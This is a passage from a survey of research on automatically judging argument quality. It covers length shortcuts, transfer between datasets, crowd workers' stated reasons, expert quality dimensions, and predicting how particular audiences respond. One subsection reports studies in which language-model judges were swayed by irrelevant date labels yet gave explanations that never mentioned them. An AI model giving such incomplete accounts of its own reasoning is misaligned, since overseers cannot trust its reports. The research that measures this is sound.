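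The models in the right-hand column were trained on IBM-EviConv, where length was almost useless. Their results show that a model can learn to judge without relying on length, but training on UKPConvArg1 does much less to prevent that reliance. To find out how far a model trained on UKPConvArg1 depends on length, researchers would have to test it on IBM-EviConv without retraining it. Gleize and colleagues ran a test close to the reverse, taking the network trained on pairs of similar length and testing it on 458 new pairs with larger differences in length, where its accuracy was 0.69.

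They also compared the network with the length baseline on UKPConvArg1, using pairs for which people had given a single reason. The network made fewer mistakes than the baseline where people mentioned poor language, irrelevance or mere opinion. It made more where they said that one argument had more details or that one lacked support. Its error rate was 57% higher where people praised an argument for being balanced, though only 3% of the pairs were of this kind. The network had evidently learned about presentation and relevance, but counting characters was a better way to identify the argument with more content.

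Controlling for length does not remove every shortcut. In the pairs the network got right, the more convincing sentence was more likely to contain words such as "found" and "conducted", which are typical of studies and polls, or "supreme", as in Supreme Court. The less convincing sentence more often had "said" or "proposed". These words are a reasonable guide to a source's reliability, one of the criteria IBM's experts named. But a network that relied on them could also wrongly pick a sentence about a worthless study as the more convincing one.

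Matching arguments by length also has a drawback, because pairs of equal length will contain few cases where readers rightly prefer an argument for giving three reasons instead of one. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* matches the lengths within each pair and also limits arguments to 36 words. The length baseline falls to 0.55 on its pairs, but the paper acknowledges that the limit may prevent a system from learning to judge long arguments. Wachsmuth and Werner add that the limit also rules out deeper reasoning.

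### Testing a model on a different dataset

Researchers can look for shortcuts by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another, since a shortcut that works in one may fail in the other. Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, did this with BERT and four collections. UKPConvArg1 and SwanRank came from debate websites. SwanRank's 5,375 arguments are scored for how easy they are to interpret. IBM-ArgQ, from 2019, and the larger IBM-Rank, by Gretz and colleagues, are IBM's two collections of recommendation scores. The table gives the model's Pearson correlations with people's scores on topics it had not seen.

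| Trained on | UKPConvArg1 | SwanRank | IBM-ArgQ | IBM-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 (1,052 arguments) | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| SwanRank (5,375) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| IBM-ArgQ (5,300) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| IBM-Rank (30,497) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| The other three together | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

A model trained on UKPConvArg1 was almost useless on IBM-Rank, with a correlation of 0.03. Length alone correlates at 0.21 with the IBM-Rank scores, even though IBM capped the arguments at 210 characters, so dependence on length can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem is probably a lack of training data, since fewer than 700 arguments were left for training after the researchers set some topics aside. BERT also did poorly on UKPConvArg1 itself, where its best result was 0.26, while Potash and colleagues had reached 0.35 with length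 alone.

Fromm and colleagues argue that the source of the arguments matters more than the question put to the annotators, that the different notions of quality are compatible, and that one model can cover them all if it is trained on every available dataset. Their main evidence is the bottom row of the table, where training on the other three collections worked about as well as training on the collection being tested, or better.

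But the other three collections always included one from the same kind of source as the test collection. The model tested on IBM-Rank had trained on IBM-ArgQ, which gave 0.39 by itself, and the model tested on SwanRank had trained on UKPConvArg1, which gave 0.43. A harder test would be to train on both debate-site collections and test on IBM's arguments. The comparison between sources and notions of quality is also uneven, because the two IBM collections share a source, a question and a tight length limit. Only the two debate-site collections allow a comparison of different questions within the same source.

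Models trained on the IBM data do seem to transfer better to other datasets. SwanRank and IBM-ArgQ are about the same size, but the model trained on IBM-ArgQ reached 0.28 on SwanRank, while the model trained on SwanRank reached only 0.17 on IBM-ArgQ and 0.08 on IBM-Rank. The length limit may have forced the model to learn something more general, but the difference could equally be due to IBM-ArgQ's wider range of topics (11, compared with SwanRank's four).

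A model can predict quality scores modestly well without being trained on them. Fromm and colleagues trained a larger BERT model only to detect evidence in Wikipedia sentences, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with the quality scores in IBM-Rank, compared with 0.47 for a model trained on IBM-Rank itself. People may therefore judge these short arguments largely by whether they seem to contain evidence.

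Newer work on a related task gives more reason for caution. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four BERT-like models on 17 datasets. The models had to decide whether a sentence is an argument at all, not how good it is. F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 here. Models averaged 0.79 when tested on the dataset they had trained on. On a different dataset, 97% of the results were below that average and 62% were below 0.65.

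In one dataset, the labels depend on five expressions, such as "so", "if" and "but". Models trained on it scored up to 0.96 on new sentences from the same dataset, but no more than 0.63 on any other. The models had learned how the dataset's creators labelled sentences, which was little help in recognising arguments elsewhere.

Feger and colleagues also removed function words, linking words and punctuation, which left about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". For three of the four models, the average score across datasets fell by 0.02 or less, but this is weak evidence because those scores were already close to guessing. The results within each dataset are more informative. There, the best score fell by about 0.07 on average, or 0.05 without the dataset that depends on five expressions.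 So the models could still recognise most arguments from their subject matter, without the words that connect a reason to a conclusion.

The models transfer poorly partly because of shortcuts and partly because the datasets define an argument in different ways, and one model can't satisfy every definition. Training on 16 datasets before testing on the seventeenth raised the models' average scores from 0.56–0.61 to 0.63–0.66.

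Judging quality is probably harder than recognising arguments. In experiments by Fromm and colleagues, models trained on other tasks transferred less well to judging quality than to recognising arguments or evidence. Ajjour and colleagues found in 2026 that quality assessment seemed to be the hardest argumentation skill for large language models. It was also the skill on which larger models had the smallest advantage over smaller ones from the same family.

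## Whether models pick up the reasons people give

The crowd workers who judged the 2016 pairs also had to write a reason for each choice. Later that year, Habernal and Gurevych turned these reasons into another collection, UKPConvArg2, in *What makes a convincing argument?* Researchers can use it to test whether a model recognises the faults and merits people mention, not just which argument they prefer.

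### From written reasons to labels

A single explanation often makes several points. One worker wrote that the better argument "gives more reasons and goes into detail" and that the other "only has one fact". Software split such sentences into about 70,000 separate points, called reason units, and matched each one to the argument it described.

Habernal and Gurevych took their labels from the reasons themselves rather than from argumentation theory. After several pilot rounds they had 19 labels, too many for an untrained person to choose from at once, so they arranged them in a decision tree where each answer leads to a narrower question. A worker labelling a criticism, for example, chose between language, reasoning, and failure to make a real argument on the topic, and then picked a specific fault such as bad grammar. Over two weeks, 776 workers labelled 26,000 units. Five workers labelled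 each unit, and MACE combined their answers. The workers didn't see the arguments, so a label describes what someone wrote about an argument, whether or not the comment was fair.

The cleaning removed about 10,000 units. Of these, 3,859 explained nothing or were too specific to the topic, and dropping them eliminated two of the 19 labels. Another 2,455 praised the losing argument or criticised the winner, so the cleaning removed any admission that the loser did something better. The last 3,790 contradicted another unit about the same argument. For instance, if argument B lost to A because it was off topic, it can't also have beaten C because it stuck to the topic. Habernal and Gurevych resolved these contradictions by keeping the unit whose author and labellers had the better competence scores. This rule makes sense for relevance to the topic, but other merits, such as clarity, depend on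 which rival the argument is compared with.

The result was 9,111 pairs with 17 different labels. About half the pairs have one label, and the average is 1.7. One pair contains the comment about 112,000 deaths, which beat the comment about rich children but loses here. Its rival argues that physical education keeps children fit, teaches teamwork, and is something people can give up as adults. The pair has four labels:

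- the winner has more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning
- the winner makes the reader think
- the loser has language problems
- the loser does not give enough support

Workers had praised the same comment for its statistics when the other argument in the pair had none. Their reasons, like their verdicts, depend on which argument a comment is compared with.

In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth and colleagues give the number of times each label occurs in 736 of the pairs.

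| Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Winner has more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning | 536 |
| Loser has no credible evidence or facts | 115 |
| Winner is clear and well written | 86 |
| Winner is objective or discusses other views | 79 |
| Winner is more credible or confident | 68 |
| Loser is only an opinion or a rant | 64 |
| Loser has language problems, or uses humour or sarcasm | 55 |
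| Loser is generally weak or vague | 50 |
| Winner is well thought through | 39 |
| Loser is nonsense or confusing | 37 |
| Loser is abusive | 34 |
| Winner sticks to the topic | 34 |
| Winner makes the reader think | 26 |
| Loser is unclear or hard to follow | 18 |
| Loser uses irrelevant reasons | 16 |
| Loser has less reasoning or too little | 11 |
| Loser is off topic | 10 |

The top label applies to 73% of these pairs. It combines having more to say with reasoning better, so we can't tell from it whether readers favor length itself or what longer arguments tend to contain.

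To check the labels, Habernal and Gurevych showed workers 500 pairs, each with its real labels and a false set made by randomly replacing a few of them. Workers picked the real set as the better explanation 82% of the time. The test was fairly easy. For the pair above, the false set wrongly described the comment about deaths as abusive and off topic. The 82% also covers only the 235 pairs that remained after Habernal and Gurevych filtered the answers with MACE, so the missing pairs may be the ones that workers found harder.

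### Predicting the labels

Habernal and Gurevych first tried to predict all the labels of a pair. They used a BiLSTM like the one that had predicted verdicts, but with 17 outputs instead of one. A second version added attention and scanned the text for informative sequences of two to seven words. The input to both models indicated which argument had won. The test was stricter than for verdicts, because the training data excluded both sides of the debate being tested.

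There is little sign that either the BiLSTM or its more elaborate version learned to tell one reason from another. The BiLSTM's top-ranked label was wrong for 29% of pairs, and the elaborate version's was wrong for 32%. A program that always chose the most common label would be wrong for only 27% of the 736 pairs in the table, although those pairs are not a random sample, so the figure for the whole collection may differ somewhat. Habernal and Gurevych also found that the elaborate version seldom predicted any label other than the most common one.

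A simpler task was to identify what was wrong with the losing argument. Habernal and Gurevych used the 3,710 pairs in which the losing argument had a single label and merged the faults into three kinds: language and presentation (856 pairs), reasoning and facts (1,203), and text that was off topic, nonsense or not an argument (1,651).

They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's "language" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real language faults that it finds. F1 is high only if both are:

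F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For language faults, the BiLSTM with attention had a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.625, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.38. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three kinds of fault, so rare kinds count as much as common ones. The table's accuracies and last two rows follow from the published recall figures and the number of pairs of each kind.

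| Method | Language | Reasoning | Off topic or no argument | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 44% |
| BiLSTM | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 35% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 36% |
| Always the commonest fault | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Random guess | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 33% |

The two neural models clearly beat the SVM on macro-F1, but mostly because the SVM gave the most common answer for nine in ten pairs. The neural models were barely better than random guessing. Both labelled more than half of the faults as language problems, although these were the rarest kind.

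Similar models had predicted verdicts with an accuracy of 76 to 78%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the difference comes from the task, which had about a third as many examples and three possible answers instead of two. The models also had to spot off-topic arguments without seeing the debate question, which Habernal and Gurevych suggest adding. The labels are incomplete too, because a comment criticized for bad spelling may also be badly reasoned, even if nobody mentioned it. Nobody measured how well people do on the same task, so the best achievable score could be well below 1.

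Habernal and Gurevych trained new models to predict faults, so these results don't show what the verdict models relied on. A verdict model could use bad spelling to pick a winner even if another model, trained on a few thousand labels, failed to identify it as the fault. The results do show that a model can pick the winner without being able to tell what was wrong with the loser. An SVM with much the same features did well on verdicts, but on faults it did no better than always giving the same answer. Habernal and Gurevych read the errors and found that the attention model had begun to recognise abuse, sarcasm and slang. Both neural models missed nonsense and fallacies that look like real arguments, which take logic and knowledge of the world to detect.

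### Fifteen dimensions from theory

Argumentation theorists have their own lists of what makes an argument good. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth and colleagues combined them into 15 dimensions. The main ones are cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, each with several parts. Another dimension, overall quality, sums up the rest. Ivanova and colleagues report that the scheme is now widely used and has guided several later datasets.

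To try it out, the researchers took ten texts from each of the 32 topics in UKPConvArg1, five from the top of the crowd's ranking and five from further down. Three of the researchers scored all 320 texts from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on every dimension. All three judged 304 of the texts to be arguments. The collection is called Dagstuhl-15512, after the seminar where the work began.

The table gives the agreement between the two experts who agreed most on each dimension, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but on an ordered scale it counts close scores as a smaller disagreement than scores far apart. The last column, from *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, gives the Kendall correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd's verdicts on the 736 pairs.

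| Dimension | What a high score means | Expert agreement | Match with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Local acceptability | Premises worth believing | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Local relevance | Premises that bear on the conclusion | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Local sufficiency | Premises that give enough support | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| **Effectiveness** | Persuades the audience | 0.45 | 0.59 |
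| Credibility | Makes the author seem trustworthy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Emotional appeal | Stirs emotions that open readers to the argument | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Clarity | Correct, unambiguous language that stays on the issue | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Appropriateness | Language that suits the issue | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Arrangement | Points in the right order | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| **Reasonableness** | Helps to resolve the issue acceptably | 0.50 | 0.63 |
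| Global acceptability | The audience accepts the argument and its tone | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Global relevance | Helps people reach a conclusion | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Global sufficiency | Answers the likely objections | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| **Overall quality** | Good on the whole | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The experts' agreement was moderate at best, even with the expert who differed most left out. All three gave the same score for overall quality to 44% of the arguments, compared with 11% expected by chance. At least two agreed on 94%, compared with 78% by chance. The three experts gave one argument in favour of banning plastic water bottles scores of 3, 2 and 1 for effectiveness.

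The experts' scores match the crowd's verdicts fairly well, and almost equally well on most dimensions. Effectiveness is the closest in meaning to convincingness, but it correlates slightly less with the verdicts than arrangement does. This is probably because the dimensions overlap. Overall quality correlates at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness, so an expert who liked an argument probably gave it high scores on every dimension. The match therefore suggests that experts and the crowd prefer similar arguments, but it does not show which property either group responded to.

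Wachsmuth and colleagues also compared the experts' scores with the reasons crowd workers gave. In all 34 pairs where workers called the loser abusive, the experts scored the winner higher for global acceptability, a correlation of 1.00. Where workers found the loser unclear, the correlation with the experts' clarity scores was 0.91. The researchers conclude that theory covers nearly all the reasons people give in practice.

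Their evidence for this is weaker than the high correlations suggest. Each correlation covers only the pairs with a given label, and when someone names a specific fault, the losing argument is often worse in every respect. Where the losing argument was labelled abusive, the correlation is also 0.86 for cogency and 0.80 for emotional appeal. Where workers complained about language problems, it is only 0.70 for clarity, whose definition requires correct language, but 0.86 for global relevance. The researchers warn that rare labels inflate the figures and acknowledge that some dimensions are hard to separate.

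The average scores suggest that many of the reasons people give depend on which arguments are being compared. Arguments that lost for lack of evidence averaged 1.55 for overall quality, almost the same as the 1.57 for arguments that won for having more details or better reasoning. Being off topic depended less on the comparison, and arguments that lost for that reason averaged 1.13. A model that reads one argument at a time may therefore be unable to predict some of the reasons people give, however well it understands the text.

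Untrained people can apply the scheme to some extent. Ten crowd workers rated each of the 304 arguments, and their average score for overall quality agreed with the experts' at an alpha of 0.43. One group of five also reached 0.43 but the other reached only 0.28, so the result depended on who took part. Romberg and colleagues list a later version with ratings from 108 students. Ajjour and colleagues based the rating task in their benchmark on the original scores.

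### Predicting the experts' scores

Wachsmuth and Werner, whose length features predicted overall quality well, trained SVMs for all 15 dimensions. For 11 of these, the SVMs with all eight types of feature did significantly better than always guessing the average score. The exceptions were local relevance, clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. After length, the most useful features were signs of subjectivity, such as pronouns, emojis and words that express certainty or doubt.

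A program can predict scores for a dimension without assessing the property it describes. The largest improvement was for local sufficiency, although none of the features captures whether premises support a conclusion. The closest one only estimates which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. The features also predicted one expert's scores well and another's hardly at all. Wachsmuth and Werner note that the first expert may have been more reliable or more influenced by the surface of the text.

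They also measured how far each expert's scores were from the majority score. For overall quality, the experts' average errors were 0.14, 0.26 and 0.27, and the SVM's was 0.36. Although the experts' scores helped to determine the majority score, one expert was further from it than the SVM on five dimensions, including appropriateness, where the expert's error was 0.46 and the SVM's was 0.28.

### Are stated reasons the real causes?

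So far the models have been judged against the reasons people wrote down, which may not be what convinced them. One worker admitted that they stopped reading the comment about deaths at the word "cuhz". Another worker chose the same winner but mentioned only that the comment about deaths had a single fact. This worker may also have reacted to the spelling and then given a more respectable reason. Because workers had to give a reason, "more details" was also a safe answer for almost any longer winner.

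The experts' scores suggest that workers usually mentioned properties the arguments really had. But an argument can contain few facts without that being why a reader rejected it. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the property and ask readers to judge the argument again.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* used GPT-4o to change the emotion in arguments while keeping their content. The experiment covered 250 pairs in English and German, 50 of them from Dagstuhl-15512, and raters gave the rewritten versions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the content. People's verdicts stayed the same in more than half of the comparisons. When they changed, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt. Eleven language models showed broadly the same pattern overall but often failed to match people's reactions to particular arguments.

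Giving reasons may influence a verdict. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rated the plausibility of answers to everyday questions, and both changed their ratings when they saw a generated reason for or against an answer. A model wrote those reasons, not the raters, so the study doesn't show that giving reasons influenced the 2016 workers' choices. But its results make it risky to treat a verdict and its explanation as independent evidence.

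Language models can also write explanations, and theirs are much more fluent than the crowd's. Elaraby and colleagues asked the nine models they tested on IBM's arguments to justify each choice. To compare the justifications fairly, they kept only the pairs where all nine models had picked the annotators' winner, which left 30 of 400 pairs from one IBM collection and 144 of 1,534 from the other. Human judges and GPT-4 both rated Llama-2-70B-chat's justifications the most persuasive, although GPT-4 was better than Llama at picking the winner in the smaller collection. Across the models, persuasiveness did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

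Criticising the rejected argument as well as praising the chosen one helped most to make an explanation persuasive, followed by length. When the researchers told a small Llama model to write two sentences for its choice and two against the alternative, the average rank of its explanations among nine sets rose from 4.3 to 6.7, where 9 is the most persuasive. How persuasive an explanation is therefore depends partly on its format. The study did not measure whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the choice.

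*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing faithfulness. Six older models chose between two answers to a question, or two pieces of creative writing, each with an invented label. The researchers then swapped the labels. Swapping "old (1950)" and "new (2025)" changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change was 71 points on creative writing, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations of factual answers, but the change was still 32 points.

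An explanation that leaves out a label can still be accurate in what it does say. A judge might prefer an answer partly for its clarity and partly for its date, and mention only the clarity. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint planted by the researchers. It adds that mentioning a hint doesn't prove the model used it, since the model may bring it up only to reject it. But anyone who reads an explanation to find out whether a judge used a shortcut needs it to be complete.

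Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a test that does not require a full list of causes. If X is the text and C is an irrelevant label, a sound judge's verdict r should satisfy

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X),

and its explanation should not change with the label either. In their tests on summaries, misleading labels made explanations drift even when the verdict stayed the same. The drift became much smaller when the judge had to write down its evidence, with quotations, before scoring anything. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a judge can ignore every label and still choose the longer text while praising its logic.

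Reading an explanation carefully is a poor substitute for such experiments, at least when the reader is another model. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language-model judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. They gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. A faithful explanation got a higher rating than an unfaithful one only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that 14 judge models rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no larger effect. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

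Researchers can also compare people and models without asking either for reasons. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 6,032 replies from ChangeMyView, half of which had changed the original poster's mind, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.5, to play the poster. They then estimated an odds ratio for each property of a reply, where a ratio above 1 means that the property is associated with success and a ratio below 1 means that it is associated with failure.

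| Property of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Uses words not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Sounds certain | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Says "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Uses lists or similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Length is the strongest predictor of success with both people and models, but replies with new material tend to succeed with people and fail with models. This is better evidence that people and models judge for different reasons than low accuracy would be, because it shows where they differ. The difference in formatting that Chen and colleagues report is less convincing. The effect is significant only for models, but it is about the same size for people, and the models supplied eight times as many judgements, which could explain the difference in significance. The ratios are also only correlations, so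 they could be similar for people and models even if the reasons differ. For example, longer replies might persuade people because they contain more reasons, but persuade models because they are long.

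## Differences between audiences

A gold label records a single preference for each pair of arguments, even when the people who judged the pair disagreed. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* gives an example in which both arguments support Raffles, not William Farquhar, as the founder of Singapore. The first, written in capitals, is that Farquhar had a boss. The second describes Raffles's plan for the town. Two crowd workers preferred the second argument and one preferred the first. A majority label leaves out the third worker's preference, though that worker may have read both arguments carefully and liked the blunt one better.

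### What one label hides

Suppose ten people judge each of two pairs of arguments. Argument 1 wins the first pair by ten votes to none and the second by six to four. Both pairs get the same gold label, so a model that picks Argument 1 both times scores 100%, although four of the ten readers chose Argument 2 in the second pair.

Training on gold labels also teaches a model to be too confident. Under the error measure used to train the BiLSTM, a model's error on the six-to-four pair is 0.01 if it gives Argument 1 a probability of 0.99, and 0.51 if it gives 0.6. If the model trained on the ten separate votes instead, its average error would be 1.85 at 0.99 and 0.67 at 0.6, the lowest average possible.

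Even a model that predicts the overall split correctly can be wrong about most groups of readers. Here is an invented audience of 100:

| Group | Readers | Prefer Argument 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| B | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| C | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| D | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 (60%) |

A model that picks Argument 1 matches the overall majority, but most readers in three of the four groups prefer Argument 2. A model that predicts that 60% of readers will prefer Argument 1 is 30 points too low for group A and 20 points too high for each of the other groups. It can't correct these errors without information about which group a reader belongs to.

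### Changed minds on ChangeMyView

Some researchers have avoided crowd ratings by using the judgments of the people whom the arguments were meant to persuade. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) used discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 on ChangeMyView, where posters must give at least 500 characters of reasoning for their opinion. Posters mark a challenger's reply with a delta symbol if it changes their view.

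For each successful challenger, the researchers looked in the same discussion for the unsuccessful one whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity as

words in both replies / words in either reply,

after removing common words such as "the". If two replies contain 60 and 50 different words and share 30 of them, the similarity is 30/80, or 0.375. A model then had to pick the successful challenger from each pair. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It trained on 3,456 pairs and faced a test on 807 pairs from later discussions.

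The most useful features compared the wording of a reply with that of the original post. Successful replies shared fewer content words with the post but more function words, such as "the" and "of". One of the measures was

overlap = words in both the reply and the post / words in the reply.

Suppose a reply has 50 different content words and ten of them appear in the post it answers, for an overlap of 0.2. If another person had expressed the same opinion in different words, 25 of the reply's words might appear in their post, for an overlap of 0.5. The model would rate the same reply as less likely to succeed with the second person. A model trained on UKPConvArg1 can't make this distinction, because its input contains only the arguments.

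The overlap features were 65.1% accurate, compared with 59.6% for a model that used the words of the replies and about 60% for length alone. Successful replies also tended to contain more links, examples, hedges and lists, but some of these counts rise with length alone. To remove this effect, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Length could then no longer predict success, but the overlap features were still about 64% accurate. Links and calm wording also still predicted success.

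Tan and colleagues suggest that different content words can signal new information or a new perspective. This is plausible, but they do not claim to have found causes. Whether a reply earns a delta also depends on more than its text. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and hardly anyone succeeded after five rounds with the poster. A reply without a delta may therefore be a good argument that came too late.

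In a pilot study, people shown two original posts did no better than chance at picking the author who was open to persuasion. A model did only slightly better. Given one post whose author changed their mind and one whose author did not, it scored the first higher 54% of the time. Opinions expressed with "I" were more likely to change than those expressed with "we".

*What Changed Your Mind* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites *Winning Arguments* as evidence that people are close to guessing when they judge persuasiveness. However, participants in the *Winning Arguments* pilot judged opinion holders, not replies. The paper gives no human accuracy for picking the successful reply, so it is hard to say whether 65% is a good result.

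Zeng and colleagues deliberately left the opinion holder's words out of their neural network, which tracks how the topics and style of a challenger's messages change during a conversation. The model can therefore be used where no text from the opinion holder exists. On US Supreme Court cases, where it also excluded the justices' words, it predicted the winning side correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for logistic regression. But on ChangeMyView it can't detect whether an argument contains anything the opinion holder hasn't already mentioned.

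### Personality and prior stance

For *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), Lukin, Anand and colleagues gave 637 crowd workers a ten-question personality test covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The workers then used a slider to mark their position on issues such as the death penalty, before and after reading either a balanced professional summary of the issue or a short factual or emotional exchange from an online forum.

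People who started near either end of the slider moved by 0.43 points on average, and everyone else by 0.51. The balanced summaries had more effect than the exchanges. The size of these changes is hard to interpret because the paper describes a slider from −5 to 5 but defines extreme positions on a scale from 1 to 5. It also describes no comparison group that used the slider twice without reading anything, so some of the movement may be imprecision.

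The researchers then predicted whether a reader's change of position would be low, medium or high. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows the effect of adding all five personality traits to a model that already used the reader's initial position.

| Reading | F1 without personality | F1 with personality | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.51 | 0.52 | 57% | 58% |
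| Factual exchange | 0.46 | 0.49 | 49% | 50% |
| Emotional exchange | 0.44 | 0.56 | 53% | 56% |

Adding personality improved the model's accuracy most on emotional exchanges, but only by three points. The model had almost no information about the text beyond a rating of how factual or emotional each exchange was. The table therefore shows how much personality adds to predictions based on a reader's initial position, and a model that used the text of the arguments might gain more or less from it.

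Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, but their prediction results do not establish this. Knowing a person's traits improves predictions whenever those traits are related to how people respond, so knowing that someone is open would help just as much if open people were less convinced by emotional arguments.

### Political and religious beliefs

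*Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) provides the clearest measurement of what a reader's beliefs add to predictions of persuasion. Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from debate.org, where two people argued opposite sides and other users voted. Voters gave points for convincing arguments, conduct, spelling and sources, and stated their own position before and after the debate. Many also listed their politics, religion and opinions on controversial issues in their profiles.

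Durmus and Cardie set up two prediction tasks. In one, a liberal debated a conservative, and the model predicted which of them a liberal or conservative voter would give more points. In the other, the debaters differed in religion, and the model predicted which of them had persuaded a voter who changed position. The model used information about whether the voter shared a debater's ideology or opinions, as well as features of the text, including length, politeness and signs of evidence.

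| Prediction | Text only | Reader only | Both | Highest possible with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points, political debates | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| More points, all debates | 56.9% | 74.0% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Changed position, religious debates | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 92.9% |
| Changed position, all debates | 61.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 95.8% |

The last column is included because a model given only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate. If voters split 5–0, 3–2 and 6–4 in three debates, such a model can match at most 5 + 3 + 6 = 14 of the 20 votes, or 70%, however well it analyzes the text. In the political debates the limit was 75.4%, below the 80.4% that Durmus and Cardie reached by checking only which debater shared the voter's ideology.

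In political debates, adding information about the voter to a model that used the text improved its predictions by 22 percentage points, while adding the text to a model that used information about the voter improved them by only 1.4. Much of the larger gain may reflect loyalty, since voters could see the debaters' profiles and some may have given points to an ally regardless of the arguments. Voters also awarded points for spelling and conduct. For voters who changed position, adding information about the voter to the text improved predictions by only 1 percentage point in religious debates and 4.7 in debates of all kinds.

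The bottom two rows exclude voters who didn't change position, which leaves more debates with only one voter. A text-only model could always be right about such a debate, so the higher limits in these rows do not show that people who change their minds agree with each other.

A model can also learn about readers from their votes, without a profile. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) adapts a method used in educational testing to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers. The adapted method estimates a position for each audience member. In debates, these positions corresponded to the members' political affiliations.

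### Predicting a particular reader's answer

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested four large language models from 2023 on debates from the same site. The models first had to pick the side that most voters had found more convincing, or "tie". On 833 political debates, GPT-4 was right 60.5% of the time and a single voter 60.7%. GPT-3.5 was right 43% of the time, and Llama 2 did worse than guessing. The human figure may be slightly too high, because under one of the paper's two descriptions of it, voters' own votes count towards the majority they have to match.

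The models then received a description of a voter, including age, education, party and religion, and had to predict that voter's answers. This part used 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment.

| Predictor | Position before the debate | Side agreed with after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Crowd workers | 39.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4 | 42.8% | 44.4% |
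| Four language models combined | 45.9% | 46.9% |

For the second column, the models and the crowd workers could read the debate as well as the description, and they had to predict which side the voter agreed with afterwards. This differs from judging which side argued better, because someone who opposed abortion before a debate will usually still oppose it afterwards, even if they thought the other side made a stronger case. GPT-4 was only 1.6 points more accurate than when it predicted positions before the debate without reading it, so there is little sign that it could tell how a given person would react to the arguments.

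Voters' traits may still be informative despite the low scores. Rescala and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on voters' traits and their opinions on other issues. It predicted the positions they had held before the debate much better than GPT-4 did, with an accuracy that the paper gives as 58% in one place and 55% in another. Unlike the language models, the classifier was trained on examples of how these voters answered. Adding voters' opinions on other issues to the language models' instructions hardly changed their accuracy. Newer models may make better use of such information, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

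### Modelling readers separately

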